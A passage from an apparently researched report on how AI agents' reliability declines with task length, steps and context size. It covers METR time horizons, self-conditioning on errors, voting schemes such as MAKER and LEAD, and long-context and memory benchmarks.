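GPT-5 alone is weak evidence, though. The 95% interval for its 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes, which includes 44. METR also found in March 2026 that it had made a mistake with regularisation, a technique that pulls a fitted slope toward zero. Too much regularisation flattens the curve and spreads the 50% and 80% points apart. According to tdko, the correction brought them closer, lowering the 50% horizons of some recent models by 10–20% and slightly raising the 80% horizons. In Zhao's fit to the older of METR's two data releases, GPT-5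 has a slope of 1.11, which gives a ratio of about 0.29, not far from Ord's prediction.

The newer release provides stronger evidence against the half-life model. For 19 of the 20 models with enough data, Zhao's estimated slope is 1 or less, so the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Some doubt remains because METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, which would raise a ratio of 0.25 to 0.30.

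A logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less has a hazard that falls steadily with task length, as it does in Hamilton's Weibull fits. As the previous section showed, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce such a curve even if no task becomes safer as the agent proceeds. Repeated runs of the same tasks give better evidence of whether individual tasks do become safer.

### Tasks of the same length differ widely

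METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded on every run of about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed on every run of another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks of this length were close to GPT-5's time horizon at the time.

A uniform risk per minute would produce a very different pattern. GPT-5's success rate would be 63% on the shortest of these tasks and 40% on the longest, and six runs of the same task would all end the same way at most 7% of the time. In fact they did so on about two thirds of the tasks. (Six successes in a row don't prove that a task is certain to succeed, since an agent with a 90% chance per run achieves them 53% of the time.)

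Nguyen and Fithian found similar agreement across 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run had the same outcome. About 60% would be expected if each run were an independent draw at the success rate that the logistic curve predicts for a task of that length.

Runs could also agree because they share a fault, such as a server that breaks on the day of the test. Zhao checked this by comparing pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches. Runs in the same batch showed no sign of being more alike, but the check would usually miss a modest effect.

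Differences between tasks therefore probably explain much of the decline in METR's curve. As tasks get longer, more of them are beyond the model altogether. Random slips, such as forgetting an instruction halfway through, can explain mixed results on a single task, but they don't easily explain why an agent fails one task six times out of six and always succeeds at another of the same length. The two tasks may still differ in how much the agent has to remember, which the time humans take on them would not show.

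Zhao also applied the double-success test described earlier to repeated runs, to check whether the hazard rises or falls within a task. For nine of the ten leading models in the newer release, the main analysis pointed to a rising hazard, as expected if errors pile up. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on, the result was unclear for all ten. Errors in the human times and differences in the mix of tasks may explain the change. The test also relies here on its assumption about early steps, which failed for chained calculations.

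### How much reliability costs in task length

Tasks have to be shorter if an agent is to succeed on every run. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría (2026), who estimated the task length at which all four of four runs succeed half of the time. On average across models, this length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. For an agent with a four-hour horizon, it would be about an hour and 40 minutes.

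This is a smaller penalty than simple models predict. The length would have to be four times shorter with a constant hazard shared by all tasks, and almost eight times shorter with METR's original curve for GPT-5 and equally hard tasks at each length. The penalty is smaller because most tasks near the horizon either nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, so repeating them changes little.

The small penalty does not make the agents reliable, because runs with the same outcome may all have failed. The penalty is compatible with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that advances in capability have done little to improve reliability, since their measure covers more than repeated success. An average over models also does not show whether newer models are more consistent than older ones.

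The penalty can also vary widely between models. On Li and colleagues' business tasks, Kimi-K3 trailed Claude Opus 5 by much more when every attempt had to succeed than it did on average. A typical ratio for METR's tasks is therefore a poor guide to the penalty for a particular model on a particular job.

METR's data can't be used to measure very high reliability. Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the 2025 paper, explains in a note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with faulty instructions or scoring in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

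### How firm the horizons are

The logistic curve has only two parameters, so the 80% point can't move independently of the rest. Kwa points out that progress on very hard tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% horizon. More success on long tasks flattens the fitted curve, so it drops below 80% sooner even if performance on short tasks hasn't changed. He would prefer a more flexible curve, but says the suite has too few tasks to support many more parameters.

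Nguyen and Fithian address this shortage by fitting one flexible curve, shared by all 26 models, that converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. Each model has its own ability level. On tasks held out from the fit, this approach predicted success better than a logistic baseline on all 12 of their measures.

Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is hard to reconcile with a constant hazard, where each minute of human work carries the same risk of failure. An agent that succeeds on 95% of 2-minute tasks would then succeed on only 46% of 30-minute tasks.

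The flat stretch mainly changes the 50% horizons of GPT-4-era models, which lie between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the flexible and logistic curves are nearly the same. But GPT-5's original 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls inside the flat stretch, where a small change in measured success can change the horizon a lot. This is another reason not to rely heavily on GPT-5's ratio of 0.18.

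An 80% horizon can also mean two things, as Jonas Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). It can be the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of average difficulty, or the length at which it does so on randomly chosen tasks. The second is shorter because some tasks are far harder than average for their length. For one model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's method gave about 110 minutes for the first and 5 minutes for the second, while METR had published 42 minutes. A reply on METR's behalf says that METR's method comes closer to the second meaning, because it pools all tasks of a given length, and questions why Moss's figure is so low. A user who gives an agent unfamiliar tasks needs the second kind of horizon, whichever estimate is right.

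The human times are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried that uncertainty through to the final estimates:

- Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.
- A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- Counting people's failed attempts would lengthen the horizons by 28–47%. Kwa's reason for leaving them out is that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

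The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons because an error that doubled every human completion time would also double every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. The growth rate could still be biased if METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

Random errors in the human times do distort the slope of the success curve, which matters more for the present question. They place some hard tasks among the short ones and some easy tasks among the long ones, so the measured decline is gentler than the real one.

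People also fail more often on longer tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* estimates the task length at which an agent's success curve crosses the human one. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The faster figure deserves less confidence because it depends on data on human failures, which Kwa considers unreliable.

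METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and it found that agents do worse on messier ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' figures come from different work, so the ratios can't be used to correct METR's horizons, but they are a strong reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of job one can safely delegate.

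### What human time leaves out

The time a task takes a person does not determine how many steps an agent needs. METR notes that agents can often write in one go code that a person would build up gradually, and that they need to look up fewer things. The same agent could therefore need very different numbers of steps for two tasks that each take a person two hours. Converting METR's curve into accuracy per step would require separate data on step counts.

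METR also deliberately leaves out some of the work for which a ledger should be most useful. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task repeated 1,000 times, and it doesn't count a search through ten million words as a long task, because many people could share the work. By the same rule, recording 250 payments for the travelling friends would be a short task repeated 250 times. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Such work depends on memory, but METR's results don't separate failures of memory from failures of skill.

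METR's horizons also don't isolate the effect of the memory system. METR picks a suitable harness for each model after trials on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the full suite with it. When METR moved its tests to a new software platform for its January 2026 revision, it compared five models on the same tasks on both platforms. The 50% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while that of GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0. These shifts of about a third were well within the published confidence intervals, so a memory system's effect of that size could easily go unnoticed. The 50% horizon is also only one point on the curve, so even a clear gain in it would not show whether the curve had become higher or flatter.

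## Experiments that add steps

METR's longer tasks are often also harder, and METR does not count the steps each one needs. Some researchers avoid both problems by testing models on tasks made of near-identical steps, where they can add as many steps as they like.

### A running total with nothing to plan

In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the result. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the answers after those two turns should be 88 and 57. The words specify the steps and the list contains all the necessary information, so a wrong answer is an error in carrying out a plan rather than in making one.

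One study tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3, two families of open models from spring 2025 with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, although they had hardly any advantage on turn one.

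Success would follow p^n if accuracy per turn stayed constant, but that accuracy fell as the runs went on. Earlier errors in the total did not cause the fall, because Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total is already wrong.

They also tested the parts of the task separately. Over long runs, the models were nearly perfect at looking up a number and at adding two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The models had the most trouble keeping a state up to date while doing something else. Ordinary code could keep this total without error, so the result matters most for states that code cannot easily maintain, such as which explanations for a bug an agent has ruled out.

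### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy per turn might fall because the text gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own errors. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the history had no errors, the smaller models did worse than on turn one because of the added length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect after a correct history but also got worse with more errors.

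Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They argue that language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and the likely continuation of a transcript full of errors is another error. Self-conditioning would make the hazard rise within a task, as Zhao suspected for some of METR's models. It could also explain some of the clustering of wrong steps in software engineering runs, because the planted errors lowered accuracy even though the task stayed the same.

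Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to reach correct results instead of continuing a pattern, or because their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Asking Gemma 3 to work step by step was not enough. Asking models to recheck their totals was not enough either, because the checks filled Gemma's context window and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new errors while checking.

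Thinking also let models do much more in a single reply. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add up the numbers for more than six words at once. With it, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words at 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could handle 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. All these models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters in ordinary agent work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent tests, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). These figures probably overstate self-conditioning, because an agent may also repeat a mistake when it hasn't found another approach.

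*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a related effect. Seven open models answered hard multiple-choice science questions after seeing wrong answers in the conversation, and more than 75% of their wrong choices repeated one of those answers. With four options and one planted mistake, chance alone would give about a third. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, whether or not it was right.

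Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records with thinking turned off. For each record, the model had to state how many records it had seen so far, add two numbers and say whether the record's code had appeared before. The error rate for spotting repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. The rise remained when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, although this left just five late errors on each of the two machines. Self-conditioning is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The most distant repeats could occur only late in a run, when there were also more old codes to confuse with new ones.

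Serval also replaced one of the model's counts with a number that was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the false number and never corrected it. Each later step was correct in itself because the model added one every time, so Sinha and colleagues' measure of accuracy per turn would have shown no errors in those steps. An old mistake can thus do harm by making new mistakes more likely, or by carrying through later steps that are themselves correct.

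### Whether a memory should keep past mistakes

If errors in the context cause more errors, a memory that carries the whole transcript forward should make the success curve fall faster, and one that keeps only a correct state should make it fall more slowly. Sinha and colleagues tested a simple version of the second kind with Gemma 3 12B by deleting all but the most recent turns. The fewer turns they kept, the longer the model stayed accurate. The method works on this task because the latest total is all the model needs from the past. Deleting turns both removes old errors and shortens the text, so the test doesn't show which change helped.

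Serval's reminders are closer to a ledger. In one experiment, irrelevant text before every message made the model lose count in 15 of 20 runs. When the software also stated the exact count before each message, the model never lost count. Neutral text of the same length did not help, and the model failed in 19 of 20 runs. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, only four stayed correct from then on, and five never recovered.

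These reminders were always right, so they show what a ledger without write errors could do. But a memory system that helps with one part of a job can hurt another. When Serval listed all the codes seen so far before each message, errors in spotting repeats fell by about three quarters on one of the machines, but the model lost count in all 20 runs, which it had never done without the list.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on what a record should include about mistakes. In its test, agents look up values and enter them in a plan, such as a week of meals. The researchers stopped agents at 319 points after a wrong entry, edited the history but not the plan, and let either GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5, both 2026 models, continue. The score is the share of the next few unfinished entries,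 usually including the wrong one, that the model got right.

| What the history shows | Entries put right |
| --- | --- |
| The original error | 50% |
| The original error and a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The original error and a note that identifies it and gives the correct value | 66% |
| The correct value, as if the agent had entered it | 44% |

The condition in the last row resembles an overly tidy summary, and it did worse than no editing, even though the correct value was there to read. Apparently nothing prompted the model to revisit an entry that looked finished. This can't fully explain the result, because most of the loss was on other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that.

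The 66% is probably more than a memory system could achieve in practice, because such a system often has signs of an error but not the correct value. Most of the gain was on the entry the note named, and in a separate set of runs, a note that pointed out the error without giving the correct value had no clear effect.

In a second experiment, on tasks in simulated everyday apps, they stopped the agent just after it changed a database. They then varied what the history recorded about the change and whether the database contained it.

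| The history says that the change | Success if the database has the change | Success if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| succeeded | 49% | 28% |
| failed | 38% | 45% |

A false report of failure often led Claude Sonnet 5 to repeat the work. In tasks where the change had added a row to the database, such as a refund in the travellers' accounts, the model added the same row again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when the history correctly reported success.

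These results fit with self-conditioning because the tasks store mistakes in different places. In Sinha and colleagues' task, a wrong total exists only in the transcript, so correcting the transcript repairs everything, whereas a wrong database entry remains after the agent's memory of it has gone. A memory should therefore record a mistake plainly until the agent has repaired it, and only then drop it. Pakhomov and colleagues changed the history at one point in each run, so they did not measure how such a policy would affect success as tasks lengthen. Of these experiments, only the one with deleted turns shows that leaving mistakes out lengthens the horizon, and it used a task in which only the last answer mattered.

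### A million steps by voting

Giving every step to a fresh model call keeps the context as short and clean as possible. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using a system called MAKER on the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

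Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model from 2025, included the method for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, which were passed to the next call without any earlier history.

MAKER asks for several answers at each step, until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each answer is right with probability p, and that all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). For a model that is right 99% of the time, this gives:

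| Lead required (k) | Wrong steps after voting | Chance of a million correct steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Success still declines exponentially with the number of steps, but each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error rate per step by a factor of about 99. Voting therefore flattens the curve, and it needs only a modest number of extra calls. The required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the total number of calls is about s × k/(2p − 1), where p is the probability that a single call is correct. With k = 4 and p = 99%, each step takes roughly four calls.

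The formula also shows why MAKER splits the work so finely. If each call carried out m steps, two answers would count as the same vote only if they matched on every step. For the same k, the cost would rise by a factor of about 1/p^(m − 1). At 99% accuracy per step, that factor is 2.7 for 100 steps per call and about 23,000 for 1,000.

In the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes and got every move right. They also discarded badly formatted answers and answers of more than 750 tokens. Errors had been around one in a thousand for short answers but about one in ten for very long ones. Discarding these answers reduced how often several votes on the same step were wrong together. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

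The position that passes from call to call is a small structured memory. MAKER checks every write to it, because the vote covers the new position as well as the move. The same method could make the travellers' ledger more reliable. With 250 payments and a 1% error rate per write, requiring a lead of two votes would raise the chance of a correct ledger from 8% to about 97%, if the model's errors on each payment were independent.

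The Tower of Hanoi suits this approach unusually well:

- The prompt contains the full method, so no call has to work out a strategy.
- The current position and last move contain everything from the past that matters, and they fit in a few lines.
- All steps are about equally easy for the model.
- There is one right answer, so software can count votes by checking whether the answers match exactly.

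Debugging a program has none of these advantages. Two good repairs rarely match word for word, and nobody can say in advance which earlier observations the next step will need. Meyerson and colleagues accept that finding such a decomposition may be impossible or too expensive for some important problems. They report promising early results from a version that does the decomposition itself, but only on multiplying large numbers.

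Voting also helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, where having Gemma 3 12B vote on each running total brought only a marginal gain. This was probably because all the votes came from the same model reading the same long history, so they tended to share errors.

### Steps on which the vote is wrong

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports that step-by-step voting breaks down after fewer than 200 moves on a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. In the puzzle, n red and n blue pieces face each other in a row with one empty square between them, and must change sides by sliding forward or jumping over a piece of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As with MAKER, the prompt explained the method, and the model made each move and wrote down the new board in a separate call.

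Most steps were easy, but the models got a few of them wrong more than half the time. On those steps, they usually chose the right move and then wrote the board down incorrectly. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to drop a piece from a long row of identical red ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one.

On such a step, more votes make an error more likely. If the model is right 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, the right answer wins the vote 23% of the time when the required lead is three, and only 2% of the time when it is ten. The next call then receives a board with a missing piece and no earlier board to compare it with. Splitting the task completely keeps old errors out of the context, but it also removes the information the model needs to detect a new one.

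LEAD restores a little of that information where it seems to be needed:

1. The model predicts the next step several times. If all the predictions agree, LEAD accepts the step.
2. If they disagree, the model writes out eight steps in a row, starting once from the current board and once from the board before it.
3. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts a step it has already accepted.
4. Each remaining sequence casts a vote for the current step, and voting continues until one answer leads by three.

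Starting earlier helps because a step can be hard when it comes first in an answer but easier when it comes in the middle. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step in the 15-piece puzzle right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% of the time when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two steps earlier. Looking ahead can also expose a mistake, because a wrong board may soon lead to a contradiction.

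The table shows the share of puzzles that each method solved, with 50 runs per result.

| Model | Pieces per side | Moves | Separate steps | Separate steps with voting | LEAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
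| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzle with 288 moves and never solved the one with 255. The outcome here depends on whether the puzzle contains a step on which the model is consistently wrong, rather than on the number of steps. A formula based on average accuracy per step would miss this. Different models found different steps hard, so a vote among several models might avoid some of these failures.

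Both the look-ahead and the votes from the earlier board contributed. For o4-mini on 13 pieces, success fell from 76% to 28% without the look-ahead and to zero without those votes. But LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution on that puzzle, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting. On 17 pieces GPT-5.2 used 43.5 million, partly because Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first predictions to 70. With fewer, the predictions too often all gave the same wrong board, and LEAD never reached its second stage.

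These results are a reason for a memory system to keep some earlier states or source text alongside the latest record, so that the agent can check the record against them. The format may also matter. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the pieces or squares would prevent many of the copying errors, as the numbered disks do in the Tower of Hanoi, but they have not tested this.

### How many failures come from forgetting

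Memory can fix only the failures that forgetting causes, so it would help to know what share of failures those are and whether that share grows with task length. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to find out in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. (They are not the group whose model of contaminated runs appeared earlier.) They lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms, then recorded more than 3,100 attempts by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025.

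Success rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini went from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and 7% at the next three. If each level had added one more independent task of the same difficulty, compounding would have given 86%, 79% and 74%. The starting tasks for websites and operating systems were ones GPT-5-mini had solved perfectly in a trial run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, which would make the first drop on these tasks look steeper than it is.

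A judge model then sorted the 1,995 failures into seven types, two of which concern memory directly. In "memory limitation", information has dropped out of the context or was never retrieved. In "catastrophic forgetting", an instruction is still in the context but the agent ignores it. The paper concludes that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks lengthen. However, it breaks the failures down by model and area, not by task length, so its published figures do not show this shift.

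| Share of failures | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning errors | 64.9% | 46.5% |
| Memory limitation | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Memory limitation, forgetting and false assumptions together | 20.8% | 6.6% |

One caption lists the same counts for two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the model names are not entirely certain. The paper also gives 27.5% as the last row's combined share for both models, which cannot be right if neither model's share exceeds 20.8%. Weighting the two shares by each model's number of failures gives about 15%.

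These shares roughly limit how much better memory could help. If a perfect memory had turned every failure in the last row into a success, GPT-5-mini's success rate across all attempts would have risen from 33% to 47%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 40% to 44%. The benefit also depends heavily on the kind of work. Memory limitation accounted for 15% of failures on operating-system tasks and 6% on websites, but for none of GPT-5-mini's failures on databases.

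The true ceiling could be higher, because the judge looked for the immediate cause of each failure. An agent that has lost track of an earlier result will often make a bad plan, and the judge may then record a planning error. Memory errors can be hard to tell from other errors, and the paper explains two nearly identical failures differently. In one, an agent finds the total of a cancelled order, $365.42, and leaves the page without reporting it, which the paper treats as an accumulation of earlier errors. In the other, the paper says the agent no longer had the total in its working memory.

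The choice of labels may also explain why accumulated errors made up only 0.1% of failures on operating-system tasks and none elsewhere, while Sinha and colleagues saw signs of self-conditioning in 20% to 48% of failures on other tests. When two people labelled the same 40 failures, their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving agents the forgotten information and counting how many failed runs then succeed would provide a firmer estimate.

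## Experiments that add documents or past sessions

A job can also get harder without gaining any steps. What Chloe owes Ana depends on the same three messages whether the friends' chat contains a hundred messages or ten thousand. To measure how the other messages affect performance, researchers keep the question and the relevant facts fixed and add irrelevant text. A well-known early example is *Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2024), which found that language models use information best when it is near the beginning or end of their input.

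### When the model has already found the facts

A model that reads more text might do worse because it overlooks the relevant facts, or because it finds them and then reasons badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, separated these explanations. They took short problems, put the facts at the start of the input and the question at the end, and filled the space between with up to 30,000 tokens of essays. Most of the problems came from standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. In a simpler task, the model saw the values of 50 variables and had to add three of them. In separate runs, they tested whether the model could recite the facts and the question exactly.

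Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, about as many as when given the problems alone, but its accuracy in answering them dropped by 24.2%. On the sums, adding about 7,000 tokens of essays cut its accuracy from 96% to 37%, while its recitation score fell by only eight points.

Du and colleagues then removed the distracting content by replacing the essays with 30,000 blank spaces. Llama's accuracy was still 48 points lower on the sums and 7 points lower on mathematics than with the short version. Next they blocked the model from attending to the filler, so that only the distance between the facts and the question differed from the short version. Accuracy fell by 50 points on the sums and 20 on mathematics. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by up to 20 points when the spaces came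 first and the facts were right next to the question. Du and colleagues link the effect to a bias towards some positions in the input, which models acquire in training.

The larger models held up much better. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o still got every sum right and lost seven points on mathematics and one on general knowledge, while Gemini 2.0 gained six on mathematics. But a Claude model fell from 82% to about 15% on general knowledge. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of its answers were probably refusals or in a format that the scoring did not recognise. The evidence that length alone lowers accuracy is strong for Llama and a Mistral model of similar size, but inconsistent for the larger models.

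### Passages that resemble the answer

Irrelevant text does more harm when it looks like the answer. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, on finding one sentence hidden among essays or scientific papers. (Chroma makes search software for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs are unreliable.) One question asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate. The researchers added up to four misleading sentences, such as one about advice from a college professor. One misleading sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. Accuracy also fell faster with length when the hidden sentence was less similar to the question.

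In the travellers' chat, Ana's message about the hotel refund would be at risk on both counts, because messages about other repayments look more like a question about Chloe's debt than hers does.

Two of Chroma's results are harder to explain. Moving the sentence among 11 positions made no notable difference, contrary to the results in *Lost in the Middle*. Models also did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays.

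Chroma also tested models on 306 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about a user's past conversations with an assistant. Every model did better with about 300 tokens of relevant text than with the full history of about 113,000 tokens. The short version gave the model exactly the information it needed, a condition called oracle evidence, so the gap shows how much a perfect memory could help. The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they declined to answer when unsure. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't include the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it included both.

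### More recent tests

*General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 still have a weak spot in the middle of their input, even when the input is only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models answered questions about documents. The median loss of accuracy between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens was 10.4 points, and only one model lost none. Most models also invented more answers about things the documents never mention, with GLM 4.5 Air going from 3% at the shorter length to 12% at the longer.

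*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens and combined the results into one score. Raising the maximum length from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered the score by 24% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, while GLM-4.7 without reasoning lost 60.5%. These percentages understate the decline at a million tokens, because the score still includes the shorter lengths and one of its three parts comes from tests of fixed length. But the longest inputs did not fit into some models' context windows, so the test software cut out the middle, and the missing text caused part of those models' loss.

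Finding information was among the abilities that declined most. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 85 to 50, though both still scored about 98 on learning a classification from examples.

Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *LEAPS*. They found that recall hardly declines with length, and that leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 scored near the maximum even at 512,000 tokens. The tests probably explain the difference. Huang and colleagues' retrieval test contains eight similar items, much like the misleading sentences in Chroma's experiment, whereas Yen and colleagues took their recall tasks from older tests that leading models had nearly mastered.

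Scores in LEAPS fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens on tasks that required a model to track a series of changes or infer a pattern. But the longer tracking tasks also contain more changes, so length is only one possible cause of the drop.

### Giving the model less to read

If long inputs hurt performance, a memory could help simply by shortening them. Du and colleagues tried a minimal version in which the model first copied out the relevant facts, then answered from a new prompt containing only those facts and the question.

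| Model and task | Method | Shortest input | Longest input | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | Answer directly | 70.6% | 35.5% | 35.1 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | Copy facts first | 76.2% | 66.7% | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o, questions on documents | Answer directly | 71.2% | 63.2% | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o, questions on documents | Copy facts first | 73.2% | 65.4% | 7.8 |

Copying made Mistral's curve much flatter. It raised GPT-4o's curve by two to four points, depending on the length, but left its overall slope about the same. Mistral's task was easy because all the facts were in one block at the start. GPT-4o had to pick out the relevant documents from a growing set, and its copying probably became less accurate as the set grew. On the document questions, the small open models did worse with copying than without it because they often copied the wrong text.

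Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, kept agents' contexts short by compacting them often, typically to between 16,000 and 50,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost little or no accuracy on software, research and tool-use tasks. Shorter contexts should have raised accuracy if long ones were doing much harm, so either the harm was small or the summaries lost about as much accuracy as the shorter contexts gained. Lower cost was the clearer benefit. For three open models, generating text with a 256,000-token window cost 3.6 to 7 times as much as with a 16,000-token window.

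Few tests go far beyond a million tokens. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on generated conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens and found that they got worse as the conversations grew, with or without retrieval. The paper's own system, LIGHT, combines a searchable index of the conversation, the most recent turns and a scratchpad of important facts. It beat the strongest alternative by 3.5% to 12.69% on average, depending on the model. These averages don't show whether LIGHT slowed the decline or improved results by a similar amount at every length. Each conversation also has its own questions, so the questions about longer conversations may have been harder.

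### Adding sessions to a memory

A memory system can keep the model's input short as its store grows, but its accuracy may still fall. *BioMem* (2026) sorted questions about medical conversations into five groups by the number of past sessions in each history. A-MEM, a system of linked notes, answered about 95% of questions perfectly in the group with the shortest histories and 74% in the group with the longest. The groups contained different questions, so those about longer histories may have been harder. But when the model received the full history instead, accuracy on the same questions stayed high with no clear decline, which suggests that A-MEM contributed to the drop.

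Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled version of this comparison in *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*. For each LongMemEval question, they started with a history containing only the sessions needed to answer it, 1.2 on average. They then added 100, 200, 300 and 400 irrelevant sessions. These were complete conversations, some of which could be on similar topics. The needed sessions and the correct answer stayed the same as the history grew from about 4,200 tokens to just over a million.

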